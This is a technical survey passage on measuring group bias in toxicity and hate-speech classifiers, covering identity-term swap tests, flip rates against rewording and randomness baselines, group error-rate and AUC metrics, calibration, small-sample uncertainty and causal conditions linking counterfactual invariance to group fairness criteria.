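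Multi-group measures don't show which group is affected, so Czarnowska and colleagues treat them as a first look. They also recommend reporting results for each group wherever possible, because an average over many groups dilutes a problem that affects only one. By contrast, the sums that Dixon and colleagues used for error rates grow with every identity term added to the list, even if the typical disparity stays the same.

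### Direction, and the two kinds of text

In the table, Christians stand out because the classifier treats them more leniently than the others. The distances alone don't show this, since an absolute value is the same whether a swap raises the score or lowers it. Signed differences show the direction, but they can cancel out when averaged. If a swap to "Muslim" raises one sentence's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the signed average is zero even though both scores moved a lot. It seems best to report both signed and absolute differences. Of the 15 metrics that Czarnowska and colleagues compared in their experiments, only two were signed.

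Wang and Song use a signed measure that also uses the correct labels. For each sentence, they take the classifier's error on one group's version (1 if wrong, 0 if right) and subtract its average error on the other six versions. They then average these differences separately for hateful and harmless sentences. If the classifier misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that sentence adds 1 to the total for women and −1/6 to the total for every other group.

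All four of their models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. An unsigned flip rate would have shown that these models were inconsistent, but not that the inconsistency left women less protected.

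Scoring toxic and harmless texts separately distinguishes the harm of silencing people who mention a group from the harm of letting through abuse of one group that the site would block if it targeted another. Garg and colleagues' ordinary classifier had a larger gap on toxic comments (0.241) than on harmless ones, perhaps partly because asymmetric counterfactuals are more common among toxic texts.

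The Dutch study by Bauer and colleagues shows how a single average can mislead. They trained a Dutch model related to BERT on each of their four sets of swapped posts, then tested it on 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates, including short phrases such as "destroy [identity term]" and "hug [identity term]".

| Training data | Gap, toxic | Gap, harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
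| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| LLM with list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| LLM without list | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 |

The average improved in every case, entirely because of the harmless phrases. On the toxic phrases, the gap roughly doubled or tripled, and only terms for skin colour improved. Asymmetric counterfactuals are an unlikely explanation, since "destroy" is hostile whichever identity term follows it. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise to the training data, but they didn't test this.

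### What a gap of zero leaves open

A classifier that calls every text hateful, or gives every text a score of 0.3, has a CTF gap of zero but is useless. Swap tests therefore need to be paired with a measure of accuracy.

Garg and colleagues built a less extreme example by replacing every identity term on their training list with the same placeholder before the classifier read the text. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 0.61. The gap between them is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 this classifier flags both harmless sentences, while the ordinary one flags only the first. "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 because "Christian" wasn't on the list, so a zero gap between the tested terms doesn't mean the gap is zero for other terms.

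### How many pairs are enough?

A flip rate from a small test is a rough estimate. If 5% of 100 independent pairs flip, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 pairs it is a little over 1 point. If none of 100 pairs flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives confidence intervals for measured bias and concludes that most datasets for testing bias in language are too small to establish bias except in the most egregious cases.

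A comment with 49 swaps provides less evidence than 49 independent comparisons, because all the differences share a wording and any oddity in it affects all 49. Wang and Song therefore calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole templates. They draw a new set at random, with repeats allowed, recompute the result, and do this 2,000 times. Their highest rate of changed verdicts is 10.5%, with an interval from 7.4% to 13.8%.

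With enough sentences, even a trivial difference between groups becomes statistically significant, so a significance test can't replace a fairness metric. Czarnowska and colleagues found that nationality affected sentiment less than the other attributes they tested, but the differences between groups of countries were still significant. They suggest using at least one metric based on labels and one based on scores, with a significance test as a supplement.

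### Would any small change have done the same?

The most important recent criticism of swap tests is that a model may be reacting to the edit rather than to the group. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.9% of them differently. When they instead reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1% of its answers, so the 14.9% alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

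They propose comparing each swap with a rewording that changes about the same share of the text. Matching the share matters because in one of their tasks the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%. They then repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, and all five concerned exclamations and other colourful language rather than gender.

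That doesn't prove the classifier is fair. A rewording may slightly change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high. Gender swaps could also shift the answers consistently in one direction, as in the biographies above, while rewordings shift them in random directions. Using a rewording baseline also doesn't remove the dependence on template wording that Seshadri and colleagues found.

The randomness in LLMs' word choice can also change an answer when the text stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases repeatedly through six models. Between 2.5% and 23.7% of yes-or-no decisions differed between two identical runs, depending on the model, a rate they call the instability floor. Setting the randomness to zero removed the differences for three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they reached over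 the internet still occasionally gave different answers to the same case.

For a yes-or-no decision, they show that

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the difference that the swap makes to the probability of a "yes". Suppose an LLM flags a comment with probability 0.5 when it mentions one group and 0.6 when it mentions another. Two runs on the first version disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) and two runs on the second disagree 48% of the time, so the average floor is 49%. Since δ² is 0.01, the expected flip rate is 50%. A difference of 10 percentage points in how often the groups' comments get flagged adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the floor is no evidence of fairness. Direction is more informative here. In 30% of pairs only the second group's comment gets flagged, and in 20% only the first group's. A paired test that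 compares those two counts can detect the bias.

Some audits now report such a baseline. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests models that grade call-centre staff. It reports a flip rate of 5.41% with a swap and 1.33% without one for Claude Sonnet 4, and 10.88% and 9.00% for DeepSeek-R1. It treats the excess as unfairness. That may be premature, because in Yang and colleagues' medical experiments 14 of 24 effects exceeded the models' own randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a rewording. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the smallest effect its test could have detected, and uses two names for each group so that the effect of a particular name isn't mistaken for a group effect.

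The way an audit combines its comparisons also affects its stability. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies audits that compare each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data. Small changes in the data can alter who counts as similar, and so change the audit's result while every prediction stays the same. Maity calls the expected size of this change "audit volatility". It was lower when the audit took the median of the comparisons than when it took the worst one. The experiments used tables of personal data, such as income records, rather than text. But the strict ε criterion also depends on the single worst swap, so one bizarre sentence can decide the result, while the CTF gap averages that sentence with all the others.

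## Comparing errors across groups

For group comparisons, researchers sort unedited comments by the group they mention and use labels from human raters to measure the classifier's error rate for each group. This can reveal errors that swapping identity terms would miss, such as misclassifying comments on topics people bring up when they discuss a group. But the comments differ in many ways besides the group they mention, so the results are harder to interpret than those of a swap.

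Sorting the texts by group also takes some judgement. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three annotators mark which communities each of about 20,000 posts concerned. They counted a community if at least two annotators had picked it, and dropped communities with fewer than 100 posts, which left ten. A post can belong to more than one group, as a post about Muslim women does.

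### Differences in rates

Most group metrics start from the share of texts that the classifier flags, the FPR or the TPR. Demographic parity means that the classifier flags an equal share in every group, whatever the true labels. Equalized odds means equal FPRs and equal TPRs. Equality of opportunity is the weaker condition of equal TPRs alone. The usual measures of how far a classifier falls short are:

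- Demographic parity difference = highest share flagged − lowest share flagged
- Equalized odds difference = (highest FPR − lowest FPR) or (highest TPR − lowest TPR), whichever is larger
- False positive equality difference: FPED = Σ |FPR_g − FPR|
- True positive equality difference: TPED = Σ |TPR_g − TPR|

The sums run over the groups g, and the rates without a subscript cover the whole test set. Dixon and colleagues introduced the sums with the false negative rate instead of the TPR, which gives the same result because the two rates add up to 1. Pruksachatkun and colleagues add FPED and TPED together and call the total an equalized odds score, a name that can refer to a maximum in other papers.

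Suppose the overall FPR is 0.10 and three groups have FPRs of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.08. Their distances from the overall rate are 0, 0.20 and 0.02, which add up to an FPED of 0.22. The range from the lowest group to the highest also happens to be 0.22. If we add a fourth group with an FPR of 0.20 and the overall rate stays the same, FPED rises to 0.32 and the range stays at 0.22.

A sum is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was added up. Dixon and colleagues report a false positive sum of 74.13 for their original model, although about fifty identity terms contribute at most 1 each, which limits the sum for a single model to about 50. They trained every model ten times, so they probably added up all ten runs. In that case the average distance was about 0.15 per term, and about 0.11 after their remedy. Like the CTF gap, FPED ignores direction, so a group the classifier never wrongly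 flags can add as much to the total as one it flags too often.

Demographic parity has a different weakness, because it ignores the labels. On Civil Comments, a classifier that made no errors would flag 28% of the comments about homosexual people and 15% of those about men, a difference of 0.13. To bring the first share down to 15%, it would have to miss almost half of the toxic comments about homosexual people. Parity is therefore a poor target for anyone who trusts the labels, though it is more attractive to those who don't. If prejudiced raters label harmless comments as toxic, a classifier that copies them will still have a low FPR.

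Some audits instead report precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by language models. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author is glad to be gay, for a precision of 15%. The detector may well be performing badly on these texts, but precision also depends on what share of them are hateful. If nearly all the texts about a group are harmless, even a modest FPR produces more false alarms than correct flags.

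### A perfect score for flagging nothing

As with the CTF gap, a useless classifier can get a perfect score. If it flags nothing, its FPR, TPR and share of flagged texts are zero in every group, so all four measures above are zero too. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge this for TPED. Accuracy may not reveal the problem either, since 92% of Civil Comments are harmless and a classifier that flags nothing is therefore 92% accurate.

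A milder form of the problem is probably more common. Suppose developers raise the threshold until every FPR in the three-group example halves, to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.04, with an overall rate of 0.05. FPED falls from 0.22 to 0.11, but the classifier still wrongly flags the worst-off group almost four times as often as the best-off. Any training method that makes a classifier more reluctant to flag can lower FPED in this way, so a lower FPED is hard to trust as a sign of fairness without the TPRs.

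Dividing the highest rate by the lowest avoids this problem, since the ratio is 3.75 before and after. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list such ratios among the measures in use. But the ratio becomes very large when the lowest rate is close to zero.

### Comparing rankings instead

The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means that every toxic text outranks every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier that gives every text the same score gets 0.5, so it no longer looks perfect.

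A separate AUC for each group can miss unfair differences between groups. Dixon and colleagues invented an example in which a classifier scores all comments containing "short" too high, whether toxic or harmless. Within that group, toxic comments still mostly score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The fault appears only when harmless comments about short people are compared with toxic comments about others. Borkan and colleagues therefore use three AUCs for each group, two of which compare the group's texts with the "background", meaning all texts that don't mention the group.

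| Metric | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier confuses abuse of the group with harmless talk about it |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | About the group | Harmless texts about the group outrank real abuse, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | About the group | Background | Abuse of the group ranks below harmless texts, so missed abuse is likely |

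On template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning that harmless sentences containing the word received higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it more than half the time. By the sixth version, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91. AUCs were lower and more varied on real comments than on the templates, but largely the same groups had the worst results.

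### The same scores at three thresholds

The following invented scores show how differently the two families of metrics behave.

| | Harmless texts | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.22, 0.42, 0.52, 0.62, 0.72 | 0.58, 0.78, 0.88, 0.92, 0.98 |
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |

To get the BPSN AUC, pair each of the five toxic background texts with each of the five harmless texts about the group. The toxic text has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the value is 0.80. The Subgroup AUC is 0.92 and the BNSP AUC is 1. None of these numbers involves a threshold, but the error rates do:

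| Threshold | FPR, group | FPR, background | FPR gap | TPR, group | TPR, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 100% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 40 points | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 60% | 40% |

Two audits of this classifier could correctly report a huge disparity in false positives and no disparity at all, depending on the threshold each used. If a site will only use a threshold of 0.8, the gap of zero describes what its users experience, and the BPSN AUC penalises the classifier for a fault that won't affect them. The AUC is more useful when many sites choose their own thresholds, or when moderators work down a ranked list. Borkan and colleagues caution that their metrics don't show that every threshold will give the same result.

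Each group's FPR can also be plotted at every threshold, as *How AI Fails* (2025) does for posts in African American English and standard American English. The rate was higher for African American English at every threshold, which is a stronger finding than a gap at a single arbitrary one.

### Why pinned AUC was dropped

Before these three metrics, Dixon and colleagues used pinned AUC. They mixed texts about a group with an equally large sample of the whole collection and computed one AUC for the mixture. In the "short" example it worked as intended, giving 0.79 for that group and 0.84 for the other two.

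The mixture contains the pairs behind the three AUCs above, but also a fourth kind, background texts compared with each other. The share of toxic texts in the group determines how much each kind counts. With the invented scores, mixing the ten texts about the group with the ten others gives 0.92. If 80% of the texts about the group were toxic instead of half, with the same spread of scores, the result would be 0.95, although the classifier hasn't changed. The BPSN AUC would still be 0.80. A follow-up by the same team, *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), warns that the metric can obscure biases unless researchers control these proportions carefully. Dixon and colleagues had done so by making half of their template sentences toxic for every term, but real comments aren't balanced that way.

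The three newer AUCs can also miss small shifts, staying near 1 when a classifier slightly raises the scores of all texts about a group, but not enough to push harmless ones above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. For harmless texts, it is the probability that one about the group scores higher than one from the background, minus 0.5. It ranges from -0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when there is no shift. In the invented scores it is 0.34. In Perspective's sixth version, the BPSN AUC for "black" rounded to 1.0, but this gap was 0.32, slightly worse than the first version's 0.26. Even together, these metrics can miss a classifier whose scores for one group are merely more spread out.

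So many numbers for each group are hard to compare between models. Jigsaw's competition combined them into one, with a formula that Garg and colleagues give in their survey. A quarter of the score is the overall AUC, and each of the three group AUCs contributes another quarter after averaging over N groups with a power mean:

M = ((1/N) Σ m_g^p)^(1/p)

A negative p pulls the average towards the worst group. For example, if p is −5, three groups with AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 average 0.72, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.83.

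### Worst-group accuracy

Koh and colleagues go further and grade a classifier on Civil Comments by its lowest accuracy on any group's toxic or harmless comments. Accuracy on a group's harmless comments is 1 minus its FPR, and accuracy on its toxic comments is its TPR. A classifier that flags nothing has a TPR of zero, so it rightly scores zero.

This measure depends on the threshold too. In the invented scores, the lowest of the four accuracies is 20% at a threshold of 0.4, 60% at 0.6 and 40% at 0.8. At 0.8 the lowest accuracy shifts from harmless texts about the group to toxic texts from the background, so raising it might not help the group that the audit was meant to protect.

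### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If someone halves every score from a calibrated classifier, the AUC stays the same, but about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.35 are now toxic.

The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the n texts into bins by score, take the distance in each bin between the average score and the share of texts that are actually toxic, and weight each bin by the number of texts n_b in it:

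ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share toxic in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here is an invented example with 100 comments of each kind and two bins.

| | Comments | Average score | Actually toxic | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the group, low scores | 50 | 0.20 | 5 (10%) | 0.10 |
| About the group, high scores | 50 | 0.80 | 25 (50%) | 0.30 |
| Background, low scores | 80 | 0.10 | 8 (10%) | 0 |
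| Background, high scores | 20 | 0.80 | 15 (75%) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 for comments about the group and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for the background. A score of 0.80 means a 50% chance of toxicity for comments about the group and a 75% chance for the background, so a moderator who trusts high scores will be wrong much more often about the group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that such a difference is itself a fairness violation, one that the usual ranking metrics don't measure.

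The ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, and it changes with the choice of bins. It can also be perfect for a classifier that can't distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones within a group. For example, a classifier that gave every comment about homosexual people a score of 0.28 and every comment about men 0.15 would exactly match the shares of toxic comments in Civil Comments.

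### Small groups

The margin of error of a rate depends on how many texts the rate is computed from, and the TPR is computed only from toxic texts. Civil Comments has 44,484 comments about men but only 1,291 about heterosexual people, of which about 294 are toxic. A test set with a tenth of the collection would hold about 29 of those toxic comments. If the classifier catches 80% of them, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for men.

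Noise also makes groups look less equal than they are, because random errors push the measured rates apart. Lum and colleagues show that all the summary measures they examined are too high on average. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of r(1 − r)/n

where r is a group's rate and n the number of texts behind it. The same thing happens to FPED. Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 0.10 for each of 50 identity terms, and the test set has 100 harmless texts per term. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 0.024 on average, so FPED comes out at about 1.2 when it should be zero.

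Ordinary resampling doesn't fix this. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with no real differences between them, and the resampled 95% intervals for the variance contained the true value in none of 1,000 runs. With their correction, the intervals contained it in 99.7% of runs. On census income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

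The opposite mistake is to treat a small group's insignificant result as evidence that the classifier is fair to that group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how extreme a result has to be before it counts as evidence. If a classifier flags 30% of all texts, a group with ten texts needs at least six flagged. If it flags half of all texts, the group needs at least nine. When 90% of all cases get the same outcome, a group in which every member gets that outcome needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant.

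*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested this by planting a gap of 0.15 in tabular data. Its method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such small groups unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses. For text, swapped sentences could supply some of this evidence, since testers can write as many different sentences as they need.

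### When is a difference unfair?

Even a large, certain difference in error rates may not show that the classifier is at fault. Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.7, both perfectly calibrated for every group. Of 100 comments about one group, 60 score 0.1 (6 of them toxic) and 40 score 0.7 (28 toxic). Of 100 background comments, 90 score 0.1 (9 toxic) and 10 score 0.7 (7 toxic). At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 12 out of 66, or 18%, for the group and 3 out of 84, or 4%, for the background. Each score means the same thing for both sets of comments, but the FPRs differ because more of the comments about the group score 0.7, including some that are harmless.

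Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this is normal. In the simple cases they study, the best classifier that the available information allows has equal error rates across groups only if the groups differ only in how common the label is and the classifier has no access to the group. Comments sorted by mention can hardly meet those conditions, because abuse of Muslims doesn't read like abuse of women and the classifier can see in the text which group it is about. We should therefore expect some gap in FPR or TPR even from an ideal classifier. Poor calibration for one group is better evidence of a fault, because the ideal classifier would be calibrated for every group whose membership it can read from the text.

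Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing a group with a reweighted version of the whole population:

T = performance on the group − performance on everyone, reweighted to resemble the group in V

V is whatever might explain the gap. If comments about gay people are more often about politics, V could be the topic, and the comparison would give political comments the same weight in both groups. If T is then near zero, topic accounts for the difference. In experiments with US census data, people's other characteristics explained more of the racial differences in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

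Wang and Song found a case like this in HateCheck. The language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared the same sentence across groups, the differences in false positives mostly disappeared. The differences in missed hate remained, so the contents of the test can't explain them.

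A gap between groups can be unfair even when it has an explanation. People who use a reclaimed slur among themselves still have their posts removed, whether or not the model would treat another group's reclaimed slurs the same way. If V contains everything the classifier sees, the reweighted comparison may give a T of zero even for a classifier that fits the data poorly, and it can't show whether the group's errors come from harder texts or from too few training examples. If the data are skewed, for instance because someone collected them by searching for slurs, both the plain and the reweighted comparisons can mislead unless researchers know how the skew arose.

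Reweighting also cannot settle a disagreement about values. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting as accurately as possible for each group serves fairness, and they acknowledge that this assumption needs its own justification. It is easy to doubt in content moderation. Someone who writes a harmless comment about gay people has as strong a claim to see it published as anyone else, and may reasonably object to an 18% chance of removal when others face 4%, even if the scores are well calibrated.

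## When equal treatment of swapped sentences implies equal treatment of groups

A classifier can give every pair of swapped sentences the same score and still make more errors about one group than another, or have equal error rates and still fail swap tests. Garg and colleagues explain why with an extreme case in which two groups never appear in the same contexts. For example, every comment about Muslims in a dataset might concern immigration, and every comment about Christians might concern church services. A classifier might label all of these correctly, which makes its error rates equal, but get every comment wrong once someone swaps the two words. The error rates wouldn't reflect these mistakes because the dataset contains no swapped comments. Another classifier might ignore the words "Muslim" and "Christian" and classify only comments about church services correctly. It would pass every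 swap test, but all its errors would be on comments about Muslims.

Contexts overlap in real data, so the failures are usually milder. For example, a classifier might flag a comment if and only if it contains a swear word. If 80% of the toxic comments about group A contain one but only 40% of those about group B do, perhaps because people attack group B with politely worded slander, the TPR is 80% for A and 40% for B. The CTF gap is still zero, because swapping identity terms never adds or removes a swear word.

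### Conflicts between group metrics

Equal error rates don't guarantee equality on other group metrics either. Suppose 30% of comments about group A and 10% of comments about group B are toxic, and a swap-invariant classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups.

| Share of the group's comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 24% | 8% |
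| Harmless and flagged | 7% | 9% |
| All flagged | 31% | 17% |

Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity fails. Calibration also fails, because 24 of the 31 flagged comments about group A are toxic (77%), compared with only 8 of the 17 about group B (47%).

Adjusting the classifier can't fix this. If p is the share of a group's comments that are toxic, the classifier flags a share p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR of them. With equal error rates, the difference between the groups is therefore

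(p_A − p_B) · (TPR − FPR) = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

That is zero only if the groups have the same share of toxic comments, or if TPR equals FPR, meaning the classifier flags harmless comments as often as toxic ones. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) summarises the known impossibility results: demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration can't all hold, even approximately, outside unusual situations such as equal shares in every group. When the shares differ, even a perfect classifier fails demographic parity, though it satisfies the other two, as Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) note for comments about men and women in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*.

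So swap invariance can't imply all three metrics at once. Which one it implies, if any, depends on how the group and the label became linked in the data.

### Causes of the text and causes of the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out part of the answer. Let X be a text, Y its label, and Z something that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the group that the text mentions. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

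f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

This requires more than a swap test does. If people use different words to write about Muslims than about Christians, X(z) includes those differences, whereas an identity swap changes only the identity term.

A counterfactually invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. I will call this the unaffected part (X_Z^⊥ in Veitch and colleagues' notation).

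 The rest of the text either reflects Z without having any causal connection to the label, or is connected to both.

Veitch and colleagues then distinguish two causal graphs, or diagrams of what affects what. In the causal direction, the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In the anti-causal direction, the label causes the text, as when someone decides how many stars a film deserves and then writes a review to explain the rating.

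Under either graph, confounding or selection can make Z and Y correlated although neither affects the other. In confounding, Z and Y have a common cause. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more generous with "helpful" votes, so positive reviews look more helpful. In selection, Z and Y both influence which examples enter the dataset. If most romantic comedies get at least 100 reviews but only excellent horror films do, a dataset limited to films with that many reviews will make horror films seem better than they are.

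Veitch and colleagues call the association between Z and Y purely spurious if the rest of the text adds nothing about the label once we know Z and the unaffected part. Their theorem gives the group metric that a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy:

| How the data arose | Resulting group metric |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Equalized odds |
| The text causes the label, with confounding but no selection | Demographic parity |
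| The text causes the label, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | Equalized odds |

These results cover the whole distribution of scores, so they hold at every threshold.

When the label causes the text, the only path between Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect runs through the label, so among texts with the same label, that part carries no information about Z. When the text causes the label and a common cause links Z to the label, the unaffected part is unrelated to Z, and so are the scores. But among texts with the same label, the unaffected part and Z become related. If a text is labeled "toxic" and its wording doesn't explain why, the common cause probably does, which gives a clue to the group. Equal error rates therefore don't follow in this case.

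### Performance on new data

A spurious link between group and label may weaken or reverse when a classifier is used on a new source of text, so a classifier that doesn't use the link should perform more reliably there. Veitch and colleagues prove this for a limited set of changes. The old and new data must have the same causal graph and the same overall share of each label, and may differ only in the common cause or the selection. Under these conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data is also the best invariant classifier on the new data.

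This holds whenever the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, the association must be purely spurious and must come from selection alone or confounding alone. If it comes from confounding, the common cause and the unaffected part of the text must also have additive effects on the label. Otherwise the same words could mean different things in the new data, and nobody could learn that from the old data.

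The guarantee compares invariant classifiers only with each other, and a classifier that isn't invariant may do better everywhere. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which shoppers on every site find helpful. An invariant classifier has to ignore the extra detail because it is an effect of sentiment. If the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label, invariance discards nothing useful, and the invariant classifier has the best worst-case performance.

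Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT on Amazon reviews. Nobody can observe what a reviewer would have written with a different sentiment, so the researchers instead penalised violations of either demographic parity or equalized odds during training. One task was to predict whether a product was clothing, which is anti-causal because the product shapes the review. In this task, the equalized odds penalty made scores more stable when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, but the parity penalty made them less stable. Training for the wrong group metric can therefore make swap results worse. In predicting helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the parity penalty gave the best results on data where the link between sentiment and helpfulness differed from the training data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance when the link was strongly reversed.

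Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, connect group fairness to robustness without using swaps. They consider inputs that the label and the group both help to cause, such as a chest X-ray that reflects pneumonia and the patient's sex. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds for such inputs, the groups have the same average loss within each label, so changing the groups' shares within each label doesn't change the overall average loss.

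The same arithmetic applies to the surgeons' biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier has a TPR of 71% for men and 54.5% for women. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons, so it correctly identifies 68.6% of surgeons overall. If half the surgeons were women and the biographies otherwise stayed the same, that figure would fall to 62.8%, whereas the overall TPR of a classifier with equal TPRs for both groups would not change. Makar and D'Amour also show that demographic parity conflicts with this kind of stability.

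### Three ways the data can be biased

Anthis and Veitch extend the theory to calibration. They consider decisions about people and describe three ways a person's group can become linked to the label.

Measurement error means that the recorded label differs from the true one in a way that depends on the group. In their example, race doesn't affect whether someone commits a crime, but it does affect whether the police report and prosecute it. A counterfactually fair prediction of reoffending then satisfies demographic parity. Prejudiced annotators can create the same situation in toxicity data. Suppose 20 of every 100 comments about each of two groups are truly abusive, and a classifier flags exactly those. The annotators label all the abuse correctly but also mark 20 harmless comments about group A as toxic. The classifier flags 20% of the comments about each group, so demographic parity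 holds. But its TPR against the annotators' labels is 50% for group A (20 out of 40) and 100% for group B.

In selection on label, the group and the label both affect who enters the dataset. Anthis and Veitch's example is laboratory data, because people with a disease are more likely to get tested, and wealthier people may be too. In this case, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds. The earlier example with 30% and 10% could arise this way. If 10% of the comments about each group are toxic, and a collector randomly discards about three quarters of the harmless comments about group A, roughly 30% of the remaining comments about A will be toxic. The classifier's TPR and FPR for each group stay the same because the collector selected comments only by group and label.

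Selection on predictors means that the group and the input affect who enters the dataset. For example, a bank has repayment records only for its customers, and whether someone becomes a customer may depend on their finances and their group. In this case, counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration. Among people with the same finances, the chance of repayment is the same in both groups, even if the bank attracted the groups unevenly.

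Anthis and Veitch prove that counterfactual fairness need not reduce accuracy in a population without the selection that biased the training data. Under selection on predictors, the counterfactually fair classifier with the lowest loss on the biased data also has the lowest loss of all classifiers in the unbiased population. The same holds under selection on label if the overall share of each label is the same in the biased data and the unbiased population. This guarantee doesn't extend to measurement error, because the training data don't contain the true labels.

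They checked these results on census income data to which they added an invented protected class and each kind of bias. Their fair classifier averages two predictions for each person, one for each possible group. With selection on label, it was less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%). With selection on predictors, the two were almost equally accurate. With measurement error, the fair classifier was 82.0% accurate on unbiased data and the ordinary one 80.3%, but a classifier trained on unbiased data was 86.7% accurate.

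The fair classifier also satisfied the expected group metric in each case and clearly failed the other two. Rounded and without their signs, the differences between the two groups were:

| Group metric | Measurement error | Selection on label | Selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Equalized odds | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Calibration | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

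Since Anthis and Veitch built the data to match their graphs, this confirms the mathematics but can't show which graph describes a real dataset.

### Toxicity labels and biographies

Neither of these two papers assigns a causal graph to toxicity data or biographies, so the assignment here is an inference. In toxicity data, the text seems to cause the label, because annotators read a comment and judge whether it would make people leave a discussion. If "toxic" instead meant that the author intended to hurt someone, the intention would come before the text and the anti-causal graph would fit better.

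Even when the direction is settled, toxicity data probably combine several kinds of bias, each of which corresponds to a different group fairness criterion. If annotators are prejudiced, the criterion is demographic parity. If a collector oversamples toxic comments about some groups, it is equalized odds. If the collector searches for keywords, the data are selected on the text itself, and the criterion is calibration.

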